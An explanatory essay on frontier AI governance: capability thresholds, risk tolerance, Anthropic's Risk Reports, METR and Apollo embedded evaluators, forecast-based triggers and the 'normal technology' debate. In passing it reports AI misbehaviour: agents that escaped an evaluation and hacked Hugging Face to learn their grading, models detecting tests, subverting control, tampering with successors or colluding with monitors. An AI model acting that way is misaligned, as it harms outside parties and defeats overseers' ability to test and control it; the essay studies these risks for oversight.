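A common cyber threshold set at the proposed minimum would have required both OpenAI and Anthropic to act on models from April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated attack in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI rated it High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Anthropic restricted access to the model voluntarily.

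One lucky run can still decide the outcome under this rule, although Anterola and colleagues tried to prevent that by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. With the method they chose, a single success in any number of attempts meets that requirement. A developer might reasonably accept this, since even one success proves that the model can complete the attack, but then the interval adds no protection.

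A larger difficulty is that the proposed cyber threshold is based on a visible jump in capability, from never completing a simulated attack to sometimes completing it, rather than on an acceptable level of harm. Anterola and colleagues estimate that open public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to global cybercrime. To bring that below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of public access. But by the same calculation, a model that never completes the attack would still add about $50 billion, mostly through phishing and other common crimes, so a $1 billion limit would place the threshold far below the one they propose. They acknowledge that the inputs are largely their own assumptions and that they left out AI's help to defenders. Their proposed threshold is easy to check, but it leaves open whether the risk just below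 it is acceptable.

The minimum for AI research is based on the companies' own thresholds. OpenAI's involves progress at five times its 2024 speed for several months, and Anthropic's involves twice the expected progress over a year. If "several months" means three, both amount to one extra year of progress over the trend, since (5 − 1) × ¼ year and (2 − 1) × 1 year both equal one year. Anterola and colleagues then checked Mythos Preview on an index that combines many benchmarks. It scored 161, against 145 for a model Anthropic had released 134 days earlier. That is about 44 points a year, which is 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16 but well below the fivefold speed in OpenAI's threshold.

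This check measures the progress that led to a model, so if a model greatly sped up research, the effect would show only in its successors. A company could also affect the result by delaying a release. Because the minimum comes from what the three companies have already accepted, it can do little to correct a threshold that all of them have set too high.

For biological weapons, the paper describes only what a future minimum might look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a computer would simulate many combinations of their estimates. The threshold might be crossed if the attacker's chance of success at least doubled in at least one simulation in ten (the 90th percentile) and the model helped with the difficult practical stages. These estimates do not exist yet. Meanwhile, the similar wording of the three companies' thresholds is little assurance that they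 would act at the same point.

### The missing risk tolerance

Company documents rarely contain the number that Koessler and colleagues would start from. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, gave initial scores from 0 to 100 percent, and two others reviewed them all. A score of 25 percent means a framework partly addresses a criterion with limited information. The median overall score was 18 percent, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34 percent.

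Meta scored highest on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept, with 22 percent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13. No company combined probability and severity in its tolerance. OpenAI, for example, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but gives no probability at which such harm becomes unacceptable. Without both probability and severity, nobody can work out a capability threshold in the way Koessler and colleagues suggest.

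Companies also scored poorly on the last step. None scored above 10 percent on setting numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as letting fewer than 1 percent of jailbreak attempts succeed, or above 50 percent on showing that its thresholds and safeguards together keep the remaining risk within its tolerance.

These grades are for documents, and a company may be more careful in practice than on paper. A company that published a recklessly high risk tolerance could also score better than one that published none. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, one of the companies it graded. Anthropic has replaced its framework since the assessment. Despite these caveats, the numbers are still missing. Companies could raise many of their other scores by copying one another, but even a framework that combined the best of all twelve would score less than a third of the possible marks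 on risk analysis.

### Who should choose the acceptable risk?

One objection to the whole method is that acceptable risk is a political choice. Analysts may be able to estimate how many attacks an AI model would add, but expertise in biology doesn't give them the authority to decide how many are tolerable. Using a number from a risk model can make that decision look technical.

A company that sets a threshold without stating how much risk it will tolerate has still decided how much to accept. If it acts only when performance doubles, for example, it has accepted whatever risk exists just below that point, whether or not it has estimated that risk. Stelling and colleagues argue that stating the tolerance lets outsiders dispute the choice and notice if the company later relaxes it.

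Koessler and colleagues would have regulators set thresholds, and the survey by Schuett and colleagues offers some support for not leaving the decision to companies. The experts surveyed strongly opposed letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can affect the process (1.54). But they also leaned against leaving thresholds to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08), though some cautioned that members of the public may lack the technical knowledge to contribute much.

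That objection is weaker if the tasks are separate. People do not need to understand virology to say whether a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack is too high, and experts can then work out which abilities would create that risk. A panel could advise on the limit, but a government would have to adopt and enforce it. California and New York have already set part of such a limit by defining catastrophic risk in law as a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, but they have not specified an acceptable probability.

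The experts were lukewarm about every method of setting a risk threshold. Support for using expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis averaged about 0.6 each, while support for inferring acceptable risk from everyday activities such as driving averaged −0.02. Support for deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds averaged 0.54 overall, but 0.70 outside the private sector and −0.08 within it. The survey may have overstated support for thresholds because it included no direct question about whether they were a good idea. Support for a strict rule against releasing any system that exceeds a risk threshold averaged exactly zero, mainly because participants did not trust the estimates that would trigger it.

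## How can anyone tell which level an AI system has reached?

The experts in that survey had reason to distrust the estimates, because nobody can measure a model's danger directly. Developers run capability evaluations, which are tasks that approximate a dangerous ability, and use the scores to argue that a model belongs at a particular level. A low score on an easy test can show that a model hasn't reached a level, but a high score rarely shows that it has, since the model may still lack something an attacker would need.

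### Ruled out or not ruled out

Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers see a 20 percent chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, D. They give it a quick written test that a dangerous model would pass 95 percent of the time and a harmless one 60 percent of the time. Bayes' rule gives the chance of danger after each result:

P(D | fail) = (0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 3 percent

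P(D | pass) = (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 28 percent

Failing the test nearly rules out the ability, but passing raises the estimated probability that the system has it only from 20 to 28 percent, so testers who see a pass still can't tell whether it does.

The right action depends on the test result because the two possible mistakes lead to different losses. Suppose safeguards impose a loss of 10, and releasing a dangerous model without them causes a loss of 100. The expected loss without safeguards is then 28 after a pass and 3 after a failure, so safeguards are worthwhile after a pass but not after a failure. They are also worthwhile before any test, when the expected loss is 20, so a cautious developer keeps them on until a test result justifies removing them.

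OpenAI followed this reasoning when it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. After several days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports this conclusion but gives no test scores.

Errors in testing change the numbers in the example:

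| Quality of the test | Chance of danger after a failure | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 3 percent | 28 percent |
| Testers often fail to draw out the ability, so dangerous models pass only 70 percent of the time | 16 percent | 23 percent |
| The test is saturated, so harmless models also pass 95 percent of the time | 20 percent | 20 percent |

Testers can fail to draw out an ability if they give a model too little time, poor tools or clumsy instructions. In that case, the model's failure on the test is weak evidence that it is safe. Testers learn nothing from a pass or a fail on a saturated test, which nearly every new model passes. Scores can also mislead when a model recognises that it is being tested or, as Bengio and colleagues add, exploits a loophole in the test.

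### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic (2026) found its own thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" after two and a half years of applying them. Several models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models exist by the time such trials end.

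Anthropic could manage the ambiguity internally by adding the safeguards as a precaution. But it had also hoped to use a crossed threshold as evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, and its own uncertainty made that case weak.

This is a serious problem for if-then commitments, which appeal to sceptics because the burdensome measures apply only if dangerous abilities appear. Under a precautionary reading, those measures apply as soon as testers can no longer rule out such abilities, and sceptics may never have thought they were accepting that condition. The developer waits for proof under a strict reading, and that proof may come too late.

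### Has AI doubled the pace of research at Anthropic?

When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it began to publish Risk Reports, which cover more than test scores. Every three to six months, the company describes what its models can do, how they could cause a catastrophe and which safeguards are in place, and then judges the overall risk. The public version may have redactions, but in some circumstances the policy requires outside experts without major conflicts of interest to review a version with few or no redactions.

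Readers of a Risk Report can follow the argument and look for gaps. Zvi, for example, found it odd that Anthropic left cyberattacks out of its core threats in the August 2026 report. Zvi also noted that the report described the situation as of 15 July, and that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, had not used its power to request an external review. But readers cannot check the evidence that Anthropic withholds, or know whether it omitted something inconvenient.

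METR's reviews of the sections on automated research show how much an outside check can add. In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of its staff about their use of the model. METR (2026) found that the survey had too few participants, coarse answer options and a framing that could distort the results, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on this evidence alone, but accepted it because of its own later tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field.

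The August report was a closer call. Anthropic's threshold for automated research involves a doubling of the pace of progress. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of the report said AI had sped up progress, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2.

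METR made its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on test scores, computation, staffing and AI use. They compared how fast Anthropic's models had improved on an index of capabilities since October 2025 with how fast they had improved from March 2024 to October 2025.

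| Estimate | Speed, where 1 is the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public Risk Report | Below 2 |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private Risk Report | 1.97 |
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's estimates under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with other developers' models included | 1.4 |

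The interval extends well to both sides of 2, so the data do not show whether Anthropic's research had doubled in speed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. "Not yet by a factor of 2" therefore sounds more certain than the evidence allowed. "About 2" would have been more accurate, and readers would have known that the threshold might already have been crossed.

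The answer also depends on whether the rule counts all acceleration or only the part caused by AI. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI alone would account for a factor of roughly 1.7, because 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Progress could therefore be close to a threshold for all acceleration but still some way from one for acceleration caused by AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and that progress on messier work may differ.

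### Safety cases for training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that safety cases come from safety-critical industries. They usually concern the decision to deploy a system, but in September 2026 OpenAI proposed using them much earlier. Its guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* would require developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was already holding back its largest planned run until it had more evidence of alignment. It described full safety cases as an aspiration, because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

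A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes OpenAI's procedure. The training team explains how it will discourage misaligned behaviour, contain the model and monitor it. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and separately estimates the risk in a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone finds a flaw that undermines the case, the company must activate a plan to pause every affected run.

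A safety case shows which claims a decision depends on, so that a later discovery can overturn the decision. The dissenting report also addresses the main worry of Ord and colleagues, that the argument itself may be wrong. But everyone who writes, criticises or approves the case works for the company that wants to continue the run, and they may all overlook the same fault. The guidelines therefore also call for auditors with enough access to test the claims.

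### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outsiders often tested only a model's final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some of the worst risks. A misaligned model could do harm while staff use it internally, for example by tampering with its successor. The danger also depends on how the company monitors the model and responds to warnings, which nobody can judge by testing the model alone. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

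Anthropic committed to such access in September 2026, as part of its chief executive's plan for pacing AI development. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work under this arrangement. The team has six people. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto the publication of their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require some redactions.

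Redactions can prevent readers from checking a report's conclusion even when the conclusion itself is published. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe much of what was missing, but the public still has to trust METR's account of that evidence.

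In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, including METR and Apollo. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting human control, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

Evaluators can refute the third claim with a single example but can never fully confirm it. If they review 30,000 randomly chosen sessions and find no attempt at subversion, the true rate could still be as high as one in 10,000, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, there would be about 1,000 attempts in ten million sessions. This limit holds only if the evaluators would recognise every attempt they saw, so the third claim depends on the fourth.

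The terms of access are narrower than an employee's. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any restriction affects its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. A month later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just fired, urged the company to keep that promise. One of them had co-led its safety case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to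 limit outside auditors.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few people, some of them have close social ties to the staff of AI companies, and it has no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. The first two objections are a matter of degree. METR took no payment for its assessment and publicly challenged Anthropic's account of a threshold, though it had the equivalent of only two and a half full-time people. The third objection is decisive if "check" means the power to stop something. Embedded evaluators can tell the public that a model may have reached a new level, but only the company or a government can act on that information.

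### Forecasts as a trigger

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), by the economist Jason Abaluck, proposes giving outside assessments legal force and basing them on forecasts of future risk. A government agency or its contractor would run several AI forecasters, built on different frontier models, with read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each forecaster would separately estimate the chance of specified disasters over the next one to twelve months if the developer continued as planned. If the estimated risk passed a set level, regulators would intervene, most naturally by pausing frontier development while people carried out an audit. Work could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period.

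The questions have to be as precise as a betting contract. In one of Abaluck's examples, forecasters assume that OpenAI releases a future model, GPT-7, before June 2028 without stronger protections against biological misuse. They then estimate the chance that, by June 2029, an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people and access to GPT-7 contributes substantially to it.

Such a trigger could respond to research plans and unfinished models, which ordinary capability tests miss. It also includes a condition for ending a pause. But it is hard to know whether the forecasts are right. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it rates at 10 percent happen about 10 percent of the time. When Abaluck wrote the proposal in June 2026, the best models were about as accurate as the median member of the public on general questions and still behind superforecasters, but improving.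 Abaluck would first require the AI forecasters to prove themselves against people on events that happen often, such as model releases, test results and minor security incidents.

Success on common events would not show that the forecasters can tell a small risk from a tiny one. Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the error adds (q − p)² to the score on average. Forecasting 1 percent when the truth is 0.1 percent therefore adds only 0.009², or 0.000081. The scores of two ordinary models in Abaluck's data differ by 0.015, about 185 times as much. A tenfold error that could determine whether an industry has to stop would barely change the score.

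Waiting to see whether disasters happen would not reveal a system's level either. If the risk of disaster were 1 percent a year, a century without one would still have a 37 percent chance of happening, so it would be only weak evidence that the risk was 0.1 percent. The most important forecasts would also go untested, because if regulators block a model's release, no one can check a forecast of what the release would have caused.

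Using several forecasters helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose their errors have equal variance and a pairwise correlation of 0.6. Averaging five of them leaves 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 68 percent of a single forecaster's error variance, and adding more cannot reduce it below 60 percent. Models trained on similar text by similar methods may all miss the same unfamiliar danger. They could also collude with the models they assess. Abaluck would choose forecasters of varied origin, hide from developers which ones are in use and set off alarms if they communicate, but accepts that nobody can entirely prevent a model from hiding code from the forecasters.

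To protect trade secrets, the forecasters would run in sealed environments and release only probabilities, with written explanations going only to regulators. This secrecy would also make it hard for a company ordered to stop to contest the reasoning, and for the public to learn why a company had been allowed to continue. The METR assessment at least came with a published account of its method and its gaps.

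The plan also leaves the trigger level open. Abaluck considers a 10 percent chance of extinction within a year clearly intolerable, but leaves lower limits to later work. Whether a system reaches the trigger also depends on how its risks are combined. One option in the proposal is to use the largest single risk. For five independent dangers of 2 percent each, that gives 2 percent, although the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98⁵, or almost 10 percent.

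The forecasts would work better as an alarm than as a trigger for an automatic stop. Even if the exact probability was unreliable, a sudden rise could give auditors a reason to inspect a particular training run for evidence that a company or a court could examine.

### An eightfold disagreement

Human experts cannot give a firm estimate of the risk. In the forecasting tournament run by Karger and colleagues, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI specialists and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. If a law required a halt whenever the estimated risk passed 1.5 percent, the outcome would depend on how these two figures were averaged. Their arithmetic mean is 1.69 percent, which would require a halt, but their geometric mean, which some analysts prefer for estimates that differ by large factors, is about 1.07 percent, which would not.

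A regulator that wants to minimise expected losses should use the ordinary average, weighted by how much it trusts each group. The average passes 1.5 percent once the specialists get more than about 43 percent of the weight. In this case, the outcome under the legal limit would depend on how much the regulator trusts each group of forecasters, and the tournament cannot yet show which group deserves more trust.

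A forecast for 2100 also doesn't show when the danger will come. Spread evenly over 75 years, the specialists' 3 percent is about 0.04 percent a year, far below a yearly limit of 1 percent. If nearly all of it falls in the next two years, it is about 1.5 percent a year, which is above the limit.

To avoid depending on a single number, a regime could require less burdensome measures, such as more tests or closer monitoring, when the higher estimate passes the limit, and a halt only when the lower estimate passes it too. With a limit of 1.5 percent by 2100, the specialists' forecast would be high enough to require the tests, but the superforecasters' would be too low for a halt. This rule protects the industry from a halt based on one group's false alarm, but it also lets the more sceptical group prevent a halt even when that group is wrong.

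## What follows if the danger is judged low?

The strongest case for continuing without special limits assumes that AI will be very important. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, slowly enough for people to control it with laws, workplace rules and security measures much like existing ones. If they are right, drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would do more harm than good.

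### Slow spread

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people and organisations to use those products, and each step has its own limit on how fast it can go. Electricity did little to raise factory productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work. Early figures for AI fit this pattern. In August 2024, 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but so infrequently that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

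Progress is slower still where mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but the process took more than two decades because of safety limits. Hospitals that adopted one tool for predicting sepsis found that it missed two thirds of cases, although it had done well in the developer's tests. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors having spotted the illness first.

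The same reasoning supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of loss of control. Organisations give a system power over important decisions only after it has worked reliably on lesser ones, so they should catch a system that takes instructions too literally long before it can do great damage. A system might instead pretend to behave well until it had enough power to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem that developers can test for, and they want defences outside the model in case the tests fail. Testing is the weaker part of this answer, since models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

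"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could settle the question. It compares the risk to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. But AI developers keep building new models while researchers are still studying the old ones, whereas the asteroid's path stayed the same while astronomers measured it.

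### Resilience instead of restriction

Slow adoption gives little protection against criminals, because they can use a new model without reorganising a company. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who shared their economic forecast but not their view of the risks. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm.

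A request to a model for a persuasive email looks the same whether the user is planning a sales campaign or a fraud. Email filters and browser warnings can stop the fraud whether a person or a model wrote the message. To prevent biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan would improve the screening of synthetic biology orders and track access to dangerous materials. They also point out that automated tools have found software flaws at superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders made them a core part of their work.

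People who judge the danger low think restrictions on AI would be harder to maintain than controls on nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium. The techniques for building AI are widely known, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. A government that wanted to stop a capability from spreading for longer would have to restrict open models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps research. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software, then gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

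A delay of a few months could still help if defenders used it. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that testing models before release could give defenders more time. They also concede that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, none of which the US federal government manages well. Their policy therefore requires more than leaving AI companies alone.

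Because they doubt that anyone can put a meaningful probability on AI catastrophe, they prefer policies that help under several views of the future, such as early warning systems, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. Some of their other proposals do not meet this standard. For example, releasing powerful models openly would spread power and help defenders if AI is a normal technology, but it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue such measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

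### Would a pause backfire?

In a 2023 online debate, one AI researcher argued that a pause would probably increase the danger. If only some countries paused, work would move to the others. Once the pause ended, developers could catch up quickly. As an invented example, suppose better chips and algorithms make the largest possible training run three times as powerful each year. If developers stop training new models for two years while these keep improving, the first run after the pause could be nine times as powerful as the last one before it. Without the pause, people would have had a year to study a model three times as powerful.

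This is a good argument against lifting every limit at once. Supporters of a pause replied that they wanted a temporary measure leading to lasting international rules. If those rules allowed only a threefold increase at a time, with tests after each, they would prevent most of the jump.

The researcher also feared that safety work would lose touch with reality. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to study and relied heavily on theory, and the researcher thought much of that theory had misled the field. A critic answered that the failure of older theories doesn't show that newer methods work, since training may teach a model to act politely without changing its goals. Researchers could also still study existing models during a pause, though they couldn't observe problems that appear only in stronger ones.

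On this view, even a successful worldwide pause would be a mistake, because enforcing it would probably take a global authority that could become a permanent tyranny. The researcher put the chance of that at roughly 30 to 40 percent if a pause worked, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from failed alignment at 1 to 2 percent. If the two outcomes are equally bad, a pause is worthwhile only when it removes more AI risk than the risk of tyranny it creates. A 30 percent risk of tyranny would rule out a pause even for someone who put the AI risk at 20 percent. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the estimate for tyranny, which has no more data behind it than the estimates for AI. A critic asked whether that estimate applied to an ordinary treaty with inspections. If such a treaty carried a 1 percent risk of tyranny, it would be worthwhile for anyone who expected it to remove more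 than one percentage point of AI risk.

### What the events of 2026 bear on

The economy has so far behaved much as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. In May 2026 they cited Thompson's observation that US growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent. These figures support their account of slow adoption but are weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe, which could come from a single attack or a single company's model.

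Several incidents that summer bear more directly on the danger. In the best-known one, described by Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation, then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Some sceptics objected mainly to how people described this incident. In *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, Marcus (2026) endorsed a complaint by the neuroscientist Anil Seth about a viral post that called the agents "civilizations". Seth agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and concluded that developers must greatly improve testing and containment.

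That conclusion fits Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to rely on defences outside the model. But the incident counts against their 2025 view that risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. These agents harmed an outside company while still under evaluation, before any customer had decided to trust them, so rules that cover only how people use AI would not have applied. The incident also weakens the 2023 researcher's low estimate of alignment risk, which drew on how well training methods had made chatbots helpful and harmless. But it supports the researcher's point about feedback, since people discovered the behaviour by running capable systems.

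The largest uncertainty is automated AI research. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the normal-technology framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for instance through recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* forecasts that break within 2 to 10 years and argues that it would remove the limits Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before makes the break more plausible, but it doesn't show how quickly the rest of the economy will change.

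Tests of AI's research ability have had mixed results. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers clearly rejected AI research papers written by leading AI agents. According to a report by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, Anthropic's models improved performance on an open AI safety problem by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. These results are compatible if AI is better at raising a score than at choosing a question and writing a convincing paper about it.

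Forecasters on both sides have already underestimated AI. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan, Kapoor and several forecasters who expect superintelligence agreed that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. By August 2026, AI was regularly making breakthroughs in mathematics. They also agreed that the normal-technology view would have failed if AI able to do virtually everything people can do arrived and came into use within a decade.

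In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November debate hosted by Patel (2026), the more sceptical guest, Ege Erdil, gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the chance above 50 percent. Such an explosion need not end in catastrophe, but a one-in-five chance is too high for a government to prepare only for gradual change.

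### The US administration's position

On 14 September 2026, President Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. His view in November was more mixed. Early that month, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

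The November statements fit two views. If the administration opposes strong rules because it thinks the danger is low, new evidence of danger should change its position. If it opposes them because it fears losing to China, such evidence may matter less than a credible sign that China would accept limits too.

### Waiting for evidence

Opponents of regulation often argue that it should wait for evidence. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he said the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Seventeen researchers proposed a milder standard the same year, under which governments would adopt "highly committal" policies only for risks that meet a high bar of evidence.

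Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding too much evidence before regulating can delay the evidence itself. Companies hold much of it and have little reason to publish what embarrasses them. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind Bing Chat's threats to users in 2023. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and many researchers work for or take money from the companies that regulation would affect.

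A good safety record is also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. As Casper and colleagues note, *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded. The chance of nine successes was about 91 percent (0.99⁹) on the NASA engineers' estimate of one failure in 100 launches, and over 99.9 percent on the managers' far lower estimate. The nine safe flights therefore favoured the managers' estimate by a factor of only about 1.1.

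Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring food companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Uncertainty can be a reason to hold off on bans, but it strengthens the case for process rules that produce information.

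They also show that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. That history is a reason to check who is demanding more evidence, but it doesn't make the demand wrong. The seventeen researchers' standard would still allow reporting rules, which commit a government to very little.

### Low-regret measures

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress responded in August with 23 recommendations and a separate proposal for pacing if research automation crosses a danger threshold. For the recommendations, it chose measures that would have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared automation never came. The measures also had to target only development that could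 cause serious and irreversible harm, without slowing the spread of existing AI, penalising cautious companies and countries, or creating a regulator that others could easily misuse.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends that Congress provide at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. The centre could place staff inside AI companies. Developers would have to report serious incidents, including those involving models that only their own employees use, and one bill before Congress would give them 72 hours to do so. Other recommendations cover protection for whistleblowers, defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, and technology that would let rival countries verify each other's use of AI chips. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on such verification.

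The earlier break-even calculation shows why people with different risk estimates can accept such measures. Suppose a catastrophe again costs 100, and a testing programme costs 0.01 and removes a twentieth of the risk. The programme is worth 0.03 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.15 to someone who puts the risk at 3 percent and 0.015 to someone who puts it at 0.3 percent, both more than it costs. The two would still disagree, as before, about a delay that cost 1 and halved the risk.

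A sceptic can support incident reports in the hope that they will show restrictions to be unnecessary, while someone more worried can support them expecting the opposite. In the Asterisk piece, both camps endorsed transparency, independent audits, whistleblower protection and more government expertise. They also agreed that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous.

Some of the 23 recommendations are harder for people with different views to agree on. The Institute for Progress wants tighter controls on chip exports to extend the American lead over China and gain time to manage the risks. Despite their different forecasts, Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a global treaty on superintelligence. So anyone who thinks a treaty will be necessary could later regret the controls.

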